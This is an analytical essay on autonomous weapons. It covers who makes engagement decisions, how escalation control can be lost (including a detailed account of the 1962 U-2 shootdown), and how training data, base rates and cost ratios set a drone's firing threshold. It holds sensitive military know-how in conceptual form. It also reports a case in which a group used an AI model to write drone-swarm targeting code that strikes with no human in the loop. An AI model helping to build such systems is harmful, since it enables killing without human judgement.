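# Autonomous weapons, engagement decisions and the loss of escalation control

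## What an autonomous weapon decides, and on whose behalf

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Simple versions have existed for decades, mostly missiles and drones that home in on radars, ships or tanks. Image-recognition software has since given small drones the same ability. The war between Russia and Ukraine has given armies a pressing reason to want it, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack alone does not need that link.

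Governments use force for political ends, and they usually want to limit it. One shot at the wrong moment can turn a small clash into a larger one. When a person fires that shot, leaders have at least had the chance to explain to that person what they wanted to avoid. If software selects the target instead, escalation control (leaders' ability to decide whether, when and how far a conflict grows) depends partly on how engineers trained the software and how officers configured it before launch.

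### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, states that there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the debate borrows its wording from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against it. An engagement decision is the decision to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular moment, and whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what makes that decision.

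Whether a weapon meets the definition doesn't depend on how advanced it is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been finding and destroying radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets it, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal and policy forum Just Security. Much newer drones with better software may not, because their owners keep a person in charge of each attack.

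Suppose a government sends an armed drone to patrol its side of a disputed border, with orders to defend itself without escalating the conflict. One night a truck stops on the far side and its crew turns a heavy machine gun towards the drone. Who decides whether to fire at the truck?

If the drone is a remotely operated weapon, a pilot at a distant base watches the video, decides and fires. The directive defines a "remotely operated platform" as one whose operator actively controls it from somewhere else, so distance alone does not reduce the human's role in the decision.

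If the weapon is semi-autonomous, an operator designates the truck and the software does the rest. Under the directive, such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may also designate a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether a human selected those targets.

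An autonomous drone can attack a truck that no person has designated as a target. Before launch, an operator sets it to engage any vehicle that aims a weapon at the drone. The software matches the truck to that description and fires.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a person who decides. It carries no weapon itself. On the border it might run at headquarters, combine radar and camera data, and flag the truck as a threat. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known Israeli examples. Lavender scores people on signs such as their phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human always approves the strike. Wood and colleagues worry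 that the person may accept the recommendation without much thought, which would make the human decision mostly a formality. The formal distinction is still worth keeping, because a decision-support system gives somebody the chance to refuse.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service matches three such descriptions to the Pentagon's categories. A weapon with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous and attacks only what an operator has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets with nobody positioned to intervene. The directive counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous too, since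 they need no further input after activation. The border drone, for example, would fire unless its supervisor pressed a stop button, perhaps within a few seconds.

The labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, so in practice the human is in the loop. A change in a setting or a standing order would move the same drone into another category. Jamming might also change a drone's category. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" systems that switch to autonomous operation when they lose contact with their operators. Such a drone is still carrying out a human choice if the operator had already picked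 the target, but if the software has to find a new one, the human is no longer in the loop for the rest of that attack.

People make decisions before an autonomous weapon acts. US policy requires "human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, this means that a person must judge the conditions the weapon will meet and choose to send it out, after which it may act on its own without a human in the loop. That person or their supporting staff decides what type of target the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. If the weapon cannot complete its engagement within the intended time and area, the policy requires it to break off or ask an operator for further input.

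A person who sets a weapon's limits before launch controls a class of possible attacks, and the value of that control depends on how well the person can foresee what the weapon will meet. A commander who confines a weapon to two square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes has controlled a great deal, because there is little there for the software to get wrong. The same settings on a border with farms, checkpoints and nervous soldiers on both sides leave most of what matters to the software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a drone is jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards, and human control becomes an illusion. That seems too strong as a general claim, given how much the commander controls in the open-sea case.

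### From political aims to one shot

The border government wants to keep its claim to the disputed strip without fighting a war over it. This political aim shapes its strategic intent, which is what political leaders and senior commanders want a use of force to achieve and to avoid. They want the neighbour to notice the patrol and keep its troops back, and they want to avoid killing soldiers whose deaths the neighbour's government would feel bound to respond to.

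Doctrine is a military's official principles for how its forces fight. It covers many operations and changes slowly. This military's doctrine might be that a patrol under threat should fire back at once, because hesitation invites more attacks. Rules of engagement are narrower orders that set when, where and against whom a military may use force in a given operation. For this patrol, they might allow fire only in self-defence, only at the source of the threat, and no more than two kilometres beyond the line. The engagement decision, at the bottom of the chain, is whether to fire on this truck at this moment.

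Some of the intent can be lost at every step down. The doctrine in the example already conflicts with the strategic intent, since prompt return fire is likely to kill the neighbour's soldiers. A lieutenant on the spot would probably notice the conflict. They might know that talks open on Thursday, and they could back away or call headquarters. The drone has only the target categories, boundary, time limit and threat-recognition model that people have given it. Cameras and radar don't measure anything that corresponds to "do not widen the clash". Engineers can use a stand-in for that instruction, but any stand-in will be wrong some of the time. A ban on firing at vehicles with people in them, for example, would mean the drone could never defend itself against the truck.

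The drone fires on behalf of a government, but when it fires depends on choices made by several groups of people, including the commanders who wrote the rules, the officers who chose the settings and the engineers who trained the model. Some of those engineers may have known nothing about this border.

### What is in use in 2026

Whether autonomous weapons are common depends on which machines one counts. The Congressional Research Service described lethal autonomous weapons in March 2026 as "not yet in widespread development". A month earlier, Wood and colleagues treated them as an old technology, listing anti-radar missiles, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and an American anti-ship missile that can pick a particular vessel out of a group. Both descriptions are defensible because they fit different weapons. The older ones search for a narrow type of target in places where little else resembles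 it. The newer ones have to distinguish targets from everything else on a crowded battlefield, and far fewer of them are known to be in service.

Most of the public evidence about the newer kind comes from Ukraine, where the use of drones with AI guidance was growing in autumn 2026, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). But with most modern combat drones, an operator still identifies the target and picks the moment of attack, as Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* points out. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could hold the drones' course if the signal failed. Some of the most independent flying is done by unarmed cargo drones. The Ministry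 of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how they fly in groups without satellite navigation until an operator takes manual control for the last few minutes.

A few cases do look like autonomous attack. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds something to strike. It can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets with no operator involved. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia after its operators had chosen a category of target, propane tanks at a petrol station.

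According to Just Security, there are no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly denied it and US policy does not forbid it. American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Just two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo set deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

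### The test near Bakhmut

The clearest claim that people have deliberately used autonomous weapons to kill became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies him as chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. People had programmed the drones to fly several kilometres to a designated area and to switch on what he called a "Terminator mode" only once they were there.

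From that point the drones searched for targets and attacked with no video or link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told the magazine, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Humans had therefore set the number of drones, the area and when autonomous mode began, but had barely restricted the type of target. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the magazine's article, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. With that setting, the software had few distinctions to make, and the safety of anyone who was not an intended target depended on whether the people who chose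 the area were right about who was in it.

The evidence is thin. It rests on one drone maker's remarks at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kyiv's official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Because the drones sent nothing back, there may be no record of what they detected, what they missed or why they struck. Kokhanovskyy presented the test as a one-off. From this, one academic who spoke to *New Scientist* inferred that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better militarily, but an army might have other reasons not to repeat such a test, such as Ukraine's own ban. Officials at the press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence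 companies.

If the account is true, an army was willing to let software choose whom to kill, and the equipment worked at least once. The people who launched the drones wanted everything in that area dead, so this was not a case of a weapon acting against its users' wishes.

### Malfunction, bad judgement and drift from intent

The border patrol could end badly for different reasons, and one is that the drone might malfunction. A sensor fault could make a tractor look like a gun truck, or the neighbouring country's jammers could corrupt the drone's position so that it strikes a village on the wrong side of the border. The Pentagon's directive defines "failure" broadly to include software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and much of the engineering effort goes into making failures rare.

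The drone might also work as the commander expected while the people using it choose badly. A commander might send the patrol right up to the line on the eve of the talks because the rules allow it and nobody has forbidden it. The order is lawful, but it is an ordinary human mistake of a kind armies made long before they had drones.

From here on, the main subject is the remaining case, in which the gun truck is real and its crew is about to fire. The rules of engagement permit self-defence. The drone identifies the truck correctly, fires inside the permitted area and hits nothing else. Four soldiers die, and the neighbouring state shells a border post in reply. If asked beforehand, the government would have chosen to lose the drone. The self-defence rule came from crewed patrols, where firing first might save a life, and nobody had thought through what it would mean for a drone the army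 could replace within a week.

This kind of gap between what a system does and strategic intent is called drift from intent, whether it was there from the start or opened later. The fault lies partly with whoever wrote the rule, and to that extent this is bad judgement again. But people who write rules of engagement have always relied on the person applying them to use some common sense, and an autonomous weapon removes that person without anyone having to rewrite the rules. The Pentagon's category of "unintended engagement" fits the case poorly, since it mainly concerns force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and these commanders did mean the drone to target vehicles that threatened it. Tests would probably also miss the problem if they measured only whether the drone hits what its rules allow.

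## How states try to keep a conflict limited

After the drone killed four soldiers and the neighbour shelled a border post in reply, both governments could still stop, and each could tell its public that it had answered an outrage. Or the first government could shell the guns that had fired, and the neighbour could respond with aircraft. Strategists developed most of the terms for such choices during the Cold War, when the worst outcome was nuclear war.

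RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what participants believe, one side can cross a limit without knowing it is there. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because those missiles suited the job. Serbian leaders, who had not faced them before in that war, saw their use as a major escalation.

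### Ladders and limits

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn's version, in *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs, and more than half involve some use of nuclear weapons. It starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it then passes six thresholds before "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. The lowest rungs are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, and a "Don't Rock the Boat Threshold" separates them from what Kahn called a traditional crisis.

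Kahn thought that leaders face a decision at every rung of the escalation ladder and can therefore stop at any of them. According to the British magazine Prospect, he had earlier written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 suggested otherwise. His ladder is still used, for example by Kenneth Payne, who based a simulated crisis between language models on it.

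RAND considers the escalation ladder misleading if people take it too seriously. It implies that both sides agree on which step is higher, but they may disagree about, for example, whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is worse than using poison gas on a military base. It also implies that going up takes effort, when escalating is usually easier than backing down. RAND prefers the image of climbers crossing a steep mountainside with all-out war at the bottom, because climbers can slip.

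The economist Thomas Schelling studied why wars stay limited. Enemies seldom negotiate the limits of a war. Each side watches what the other does and refrains from doing, and adjusts its own conduct to match. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. It works best with limits that both sides can recognise without discussion, such as a river, a national border or the difference between using no nuclear weapons and using one. A rule allowing only small nuclear weapons would be much harder to keep, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as small without talking to each other.

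Richard Smoke, who studied how limited wars grow, saw action and reaction as central to escalation. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian military journal, he considered escalation uncontrolled when one side crosses a limit without seeing the full consequences, and the other side's likely reply crosses further limits. The essay's example is from February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from, losing an F-16 to Syrian missiles during the raid. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened. Each reply made sense as a response to the one before, but whoever launched the drone probably did not want the strikes near Damascus.

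### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND distinguishes three ways in which a conflict can cross a threshold. Escalation is deliberate when leaders know, at least roughly, that they are crossing one and expect to gain by it. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because it hoped to cripple the British war economy. States usually try to prevent deliberate escalation through deterrence, by convincing the enemy that the step will do it more harm than good or will not work.

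Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after driving back the North Korean invaders. China found this intolerable and entered the war, which lasted another two years. Threats do little against inadvertent escalation, since the side about to escalate doesn't realise it is doing so and needs better information about what its enemy fears.

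Accidental escalation comes from an act that leaders did not intend. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Reliable equipment, good training and clear rules of engagement make such accidents rarer.

Escalation can be accidental even when nothing malfunctions. RAND includes cases in which troops act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood those wishes or ignored them. The border drone's attack on the gun truck was accidental in this sense, because the government would rather have lost the drone than have it fire. If ministers had knowingly approved prompt return fire and misjudged how the neighbour would react to four deaths, the same attack would have been inadvertent escalation. The government needs a better way of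 getting its intent into the weapon to prevent the first kind of escalation, and a better understanding of its neighbour to prevent the second.

The remedies can also undermine each other. Measures that deter an enemy, such as keeping more weapons ready to fire, may make accidents more likely. A government that keeps reassuring its enemy to prevent misunderstandings may look so reluctant to fight that the enemy risks escalating.

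### What control requires

Leaders who want to keep a conflict limited have to know what their forces are doing and be able to hold them back. They also have to send signals the other side can understand, and they need enough time to stop.

To know what its forces are doing, a state must also know what its plans commit them to do. In July 1914 the German chancellor wanted to keep Britain out of the war, but he also ordered a mobilisation whose timetable sent troops into Belgium, which Britain had promised to defend. According to RAND, only the army could have explained this to him.

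To hold its forces back, a state needs an order, a working channel to carry it, and someone at the other end who obeys. A state is less likely to notice when a signal to its opponent fails. Before entering the Korean War, China tried to tell Washington what it would do, but its signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them.

After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike and then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. He had time to do so because people had to prepare and fly the mission. Machines that react to each other directly could leave leaders much less time to reconsider.

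### 27 October 1962

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, 27 October 1962, tested these ways of keeping a conflict limited. The Soviet Union had secretly brought nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President Kennedy had demanded their removal after American U-2 spy planes photographed them. Soviet officers on the island expected an American attack at any hour. On the evening of 26 October their commander, General Issa Pliev, told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his bases. No strike came that night, and at about eight in the morning he ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly.

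In *Dragon Lady Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs what happened next, partly from the recollections of Soviet officers. At 9:12 Soviet radar picked up a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. It spent more than an hour over Cuba photographing missile sites, while unit commanders pressed headquarters for permission to shoot. Pliev was ill and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, and his deputies, Generals Grechko and Garbuz, could not reach him. Both knew that he had forbidden them to fire on American planes without his direct order. When the radar operator warned that the plane would be gone in about five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down, saying that he and Garbuz would probably have to answer for it. A missile crew fired, and Anderson was killed.

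An air-defence officer could easily defend the shot, because the photographs would have reached Washington within hours and could have guided American bombers. Ivanov and Malinovsky's *Memorandum* to Khrushchev (1962) states that the troops fired to keep the Americans from getting the photographs. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was trying to reach a settlement. He had sent Kennedy two letters in two days about terms for removing the missiles, and the death of an American pilot could have wrecked the talks. Although the shot might have started a war, Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, rebuked Pliev only mildly the next day. In his *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), which bears his code name, he told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging.

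According to a JFK Library record of 23 October 1962, President Kennedy had approved a plan for responding if hostile fire brought down a U-2. He expected to be advised to retaliate at once against the missile site most likely to be responsible, and he had delegated the decision to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, in case he could not be reached.

The transcripts that Bundy and Blight published in *October 27, 1962* (1987) show how Kennedy and his advisers reacted to the shootdown. Kennedy called it an escalation and asked how it fitted with Khrushchev's message of the night before. McNamara didn't know. Alexis Johnson of the State Department reasoned that Cuban gunners might fire without discipline, but that a Russian missile crew firing "is not any accident". An undated planning paper for the same committee, the CIA's *The NSC Executive Committee*, also recommends assuming that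 such an attack is probably a deliberate Soviet decision. American eavesdroppers had tracked the Soviet air defences as they switched on, according to the National Security Archive's *The Shootdown of Major Anderson* (2008), but Washington could not tell from this who had given the order. Vice President Lyndon Johnson came closer to the truth later that evening when, worrying about the next flights, he imagined "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger.

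During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara reasoned that American planes would keep coming under fire and would have to shoot back. Within days, he thought, the United States would need to attack Cuba with full force, which would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviet Union would then probably strike American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond, at the very least against Soviet ships or naval bases in the Black Sea.

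McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to destroy the missile site at dawn, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Kennedy at first spoke as if he agreed. It helped that an immediate attack was impossible. When one adviser asked about attacking that night, McNamara said it was too late. By the nine o'clock meeting, Kennedy had decided that an attack on the missile sites would depend on further fire the next day and on news of the Soviet reply, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

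The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record that Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, opposed the reprisal against a single site because it would invite retaliation for little gain. He still wanted to bomb Cuba on a large scale by Monday at the latest.

Restraint failed on the Soviet side. Pliev had given the right order, and the men who broke it understood it. Moscow was also poorly informed about its own forces, since Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev is timed more than 16 hours after the shot. Washington mistook the shot for a message from Khrushchev. Kennedy kept control of his own forces, and both leaders had the night to think. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Malinovsky reinforced the order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles by also banning his forces from sending up fighters.

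Software might have done better than the Soviet officers in one respect. A battery set to fire only at attacking aircraft would not have shot at a plane taking photographs, as the officers did when they lost patience. But if someone had set it to protect the missile sites from reconnaissance, it would have fired at the first opportunity, without the hour in which the officers hesitated and telephoned each other. On the American side, automation would have done worse. Kennedy held back a reprisal he had provided for four days earlier because the situation had changed, whereas an automatic system would have carried out the older decision.

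### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Countries often use the same radars, satellites and communication links for both conventional and nuclear forces, which analysts call entanglement. One side may destroy such a system simply to win a conventional battle, but the other may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, because a nuclear attack might start the same way. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the scholar most closely associated with the problem.

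In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war in Europe could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation. NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted submarines in the Arctic Ocean, including some that carried the nuclear missiles Moscow expected to retaliate with if the United States struck first. With its warning system damaged and its submarines disappearing, Moscow might have used nuclear weapons while it still had them, even though NATO meant only to win the conventional war. RAND points out that the Soviet Union could hardly have warned NATO about this danger, because doing so would have revealed its own weakness.

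AI in command systems could make it easier to attack an enemy's nuclear forces by mistake. China, Russia and the United States are all adding AI-based decision support to their conventional and nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). Normally, staff officers would check a plan of attack for targets that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. Software trained on incomplete data might underestimate that risk and propose such a target, for example a radar station, as an ordinary one. If an autonomous weapon then carries out the plan, each part of the system may operate as if another part had already checked for nuclear risk.

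The Arms Control Association worries that a swarm of reconnaissance drones straying close to mobile missile launchers could look like the start of an attack, and that a faulty drone that damages a launcher could look even more like one.

Developers would have to train an early-warning model on simulated nuclear attacks, because no country has a large set of real ones, and the model might learn warning signs that mean nothing in practice. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system that didn't use machine learning falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, raises the possibility that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine.

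The same article gives reasons for calm. Militaries want their systems to work and test them heavily, and leaders dislike anything that takes choices about nuclear war out of their hands. A government that is confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to take the risk of automating them. These reasons are fairly convincing for the launch of nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But neither commitment was written for conventional drones, and such a drone could still attack a radar without anyone noticing that the radar also served nuclear forces.

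### Whether leaders were ever in control

One objection is that states never had control over escalation for autonomous weapons to take away. RAND concludes that escalation "can rarely, if ever, be controlled" in the normal sense of the word, because any party to a conflict can escalate it, and prefers to speak of managing it. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, faults Kahn and his contemporaries for relying on rational choice, since people might not act rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

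*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few have begun without policymakers' authorisation. Kahn also thought that nations were more likely to escalate deliberately to their own destruction than to reach it by accident.

The record of past incidents is good evidence against the idea that one stray drone will start a war between countries at peace. It is less reassuring once fighting has begun, because mounting losses make leaders more willing to cross thresholds they once respected. The record also comes almost entirely from forces in which a person could hesitate before firing. Control seems to be a matter of degree. Khrushchev lost it for a morning during the Cuban missile crisis and had regained most of it a day later, and a weapon that made this recovery harder would have left him worse off.

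Schelling argued that imperfect control can be useful. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly take a step that makes war somewhat more likely, even if no one wants it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

Suppose that a war would do 100 units of harm to each side, and that a disputed strip of land is worth 5 units to one government and 2 to the other. Neither would choose war over the strip. The first government might still accept a 3 per cent risk of war to keep it, because the expected harm is 3 units. The second should give way, because the same expected harm is greater than the strip's value to it. A government that refuses all risk will lose disputes like this one, and Kahn, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, expected it to get "a very bad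 bargain".

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives this argument some support. Plokhy believes that the loss of the U-2 and the fear that it would lead to war pushed both leaders towards a settlement. RAND expects some weak states to arrange their most dangerous weapons so that an attack would make accidents more likely, which might deter attackers. A government could try something similar by announcing that its border drones fire without human approval.

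For the threat to work, though, the other side has to know about the risk, and the side that created it has to be able to end it once the other gives way. Malinovsky could tell the missile crews in Cuba to stop. A government that has lost radio contact with its drones because of jamming can't stop them before they return or run out of power. Drift from intent works even less well as a threat, because people usually discover it too late. Before the truck stopped at the border, neither government knew that the drone's settings would lead it to kill four soldiers, so the risk couldn't have persuaded either of them to back down.

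## How training data and objectives set the point at which a weapon fires

The border drone fired at the gun truck because its software's score for "hostile" rose above the firing threshold. Engineers had set that threshold before anyone planned the patrol, partly by picking a number and partly through the images and scoring they used to train the software.

### One engagement, step by step

Militaries publish little about how their weapons work inside, and designs differ. In simplified form, the engagement with the truck has six steps.

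| Step | At the border | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Camera and radar record a warm, moving shape | Hardware and programmed settings |
| Detection | Software separates a vehicle from the trees behind it | Learned from data |
| Classification | Software scores how likely the vehicle is to be a hostile gun truck | Learned from data |
| Comparison with the firing threshold | The score is higher than the threshold | Engineers choose the threshold, and a commander may be able to adjust it |
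| Checks on area and time | The truck is within two kilometres of the line and the patrol's time has not run out | A commander sets the limits, and programmed code applies them |
| Release | The drone fires | Programmed |

The programmed steps are much easier to predict than the learned ones. An engineer can read the code for the area check and work out what it will do at any point on the map. The model learned what a hostile truck looks like from images that people had labelled, rather than from a written rule. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. Armies want the model because it can recognise trucks that no one has ever photographed, but this ability to generalise also means that nobody can list beforehand everything it will score as hostile.

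The commander's limits on area and time can only stop an attack; they don't improve the score. No step in the sequence assesses whether firing at that moment would help or harm the government's aims.

A score of 0.9 represents a 90 per cent probability that a contact is hostile only if about nine in ten contacts with that score really are hostile. Engineers call a model with this property calibrated, but they can check calibration only against data they already have.

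### The firing rule

Suppose the score really is the probability, p, that the truck is hostile. The drone can make a mistake by attacking a harmless truck, which causes harm C_w, or by holding its fire against a hostile one, which leads to harm C_m. The two harms can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

If the drone fires, the truck is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. If the drone holds its fire, the expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

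(1 − p) × C_w < p × C_m

Adding p × C_w to both sides gives C_w < p × (C_w + C_m), and therefore

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

The fraction on the right is the firing threshold. All the costs and error rates used with it below are illustrative.

If a wrong attack carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong hold a penalty of 4, as might be true for an army that loses crews to gun trucks every day, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. These penalties lead the drone to fire even at a truck that is almost four times as likely to be harmless as hostile.

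Then a crisis begins in which one dead border guard could start a war, and the penalty for a wrong attack rises to 50. The threshold for firing should rise to 50/54, or about 0.93, but a drone built with the old penalties still fires at 0.20. If it meets a truck with an even chance of being hostile, it fires, even though the expected penalty is 25 for firing and 2 for holding fire. A test against the original specification would find no fault, because the drone is working as designed.

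The rule applies even if nobody wrote down how bad each error would be, because any threshold implies a ratio between the two. An engineer who picks a threshold of 0.20 because it gave the best results in trials has in effect judged a missed target to be four times as bad as a wrong attack, perhaps without realising it.

The rule also treats an attack on a hostile target as free, which it was not at the border. The truck there really was hostile, and killing its crew still cost the government more than losing the drone would have. To cover this, let C_h be the cost of attacking a target that is in fact hostile, such as the shelling that follows. The expected cost of firing becomes (1 − p) × C_w + p × C_h, and the threshold becomes

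C_w / (C_w + C_m − C_h)

as long as C_h is smaller than C_m. With C_w at 1, C_m at 4 and C_h at 3, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Once C_h is as large as C_m, no level of confidence justifies firing. The border government was in that position without having told its drone. A better classifier would not have helped, since it would only have given the truck a higher score.

### The same detector in two places

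The probability that a flagged contact is hostile depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 95 of every 100 hostile contacts and 5 of every 100 harmless ones.

On a front line where half of all contacts are hostile, 10,000 contacts include 5,000 hostile ones. The detector flags 4,750 of these, along with 250 harmless ones, so 95 per cent of flagged contacts are hostile.

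On the border, perhaps 1 per cent of contacts are hostile, and the rest are farmers, lorries and routine patrols. The detector has the same error rates there as at the front, so out of 10,000 contacts it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged contacts, or 16 per cent, are hostile.

At 16 per cent the drone should hold its fire even with the original costs, because the threshold was 0.20. But if engineers calibrated the software on data from the front, it will report 95 per cent in both places. If a commander responded to the crisis by raising the threshold to 0.93, the drone would still attack everything it flagged. With the crisis costs, 495 wrong attacks and 5 missed targets add up to 24,770. A drone that never fired would miss 100 hostile contacts, at a total cost of 400.

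If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flags the contact, the probability rises from 16 to about 79 per cent, and a third takes it to about 99. The next frame from the same camera is not independent, because whatever made a tractor look like a gun truck in one frame will usually still be there in the next. Engineers could also correct the score for the local base rate, but they would have to estimate that rate for a border where shooting is rare, and it may change as soon as a crisis begins.

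### Labels from outside the army, or from another war

The people who label the training images decide what counts as hostile for the weapon. A contractor who sees a truck with a machine gun will probably mark it hostile. An officer who has served on the border might know that the neighbouring country's patrols point their guns at every drone and usually don't fire.

Some of the images may come from a different conflict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Russia that began using the company's AI model, Claude, in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The group trained an image classifier on scraped combat footage from Ukraine. It divided the target classes into "enemy" and "friendly" and put Russian systems on an allow list, presumably so that the drones would spare them. The onboard model could select targets, including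 a "person" class, and order a detonation with no human in the loop.

Anthropic judges that these were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. They claimed funding from several state sources, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. So the people who decided what an enemy looks like may never have served in the army that would use the drones. If the only categories were "enemy" and "friendly", neither properly fit civilians.

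Combat footage is also likely to exaggerate the base rate of targets, because people publish videos of drone attacks but seldom publish an hour of a drone passing over farm traffic. A classifier trained on such footage could work well in the war where it was filmed and still be badly overconfident on a quiet border.

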